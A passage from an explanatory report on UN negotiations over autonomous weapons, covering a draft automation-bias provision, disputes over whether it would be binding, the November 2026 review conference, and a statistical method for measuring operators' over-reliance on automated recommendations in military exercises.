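The automation-bias line is in a section of measures that states should take "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked the experts in March to delete that phrase because it wanted the text to become legally binding (*Box IV*, 2026). Al-Monitor (2026) reported that month that Russia and the United States were among the states that opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law was enough.

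The experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument before a review conference in November, but did not settle whether it would be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The conference ended on 21 November and gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). As of December 2026, the automation-bias line is therefore part of an unfinished process and creates no legal duty.

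An army could measure over-reliance without a treaty by mixing known errors with correct recommendations in its exercises, then recording how many errors its staff accept and how much good advice they refuse. One crew's results would give only a rough estimate. If it accepted 5 of 20 planted errors, its true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 49 per cent. If ten similar crews accepted 50 of 200, the range for the group would narrow to about 19 to 32 per cent, which would be precise enough to show whether a remedy had halved the rate.
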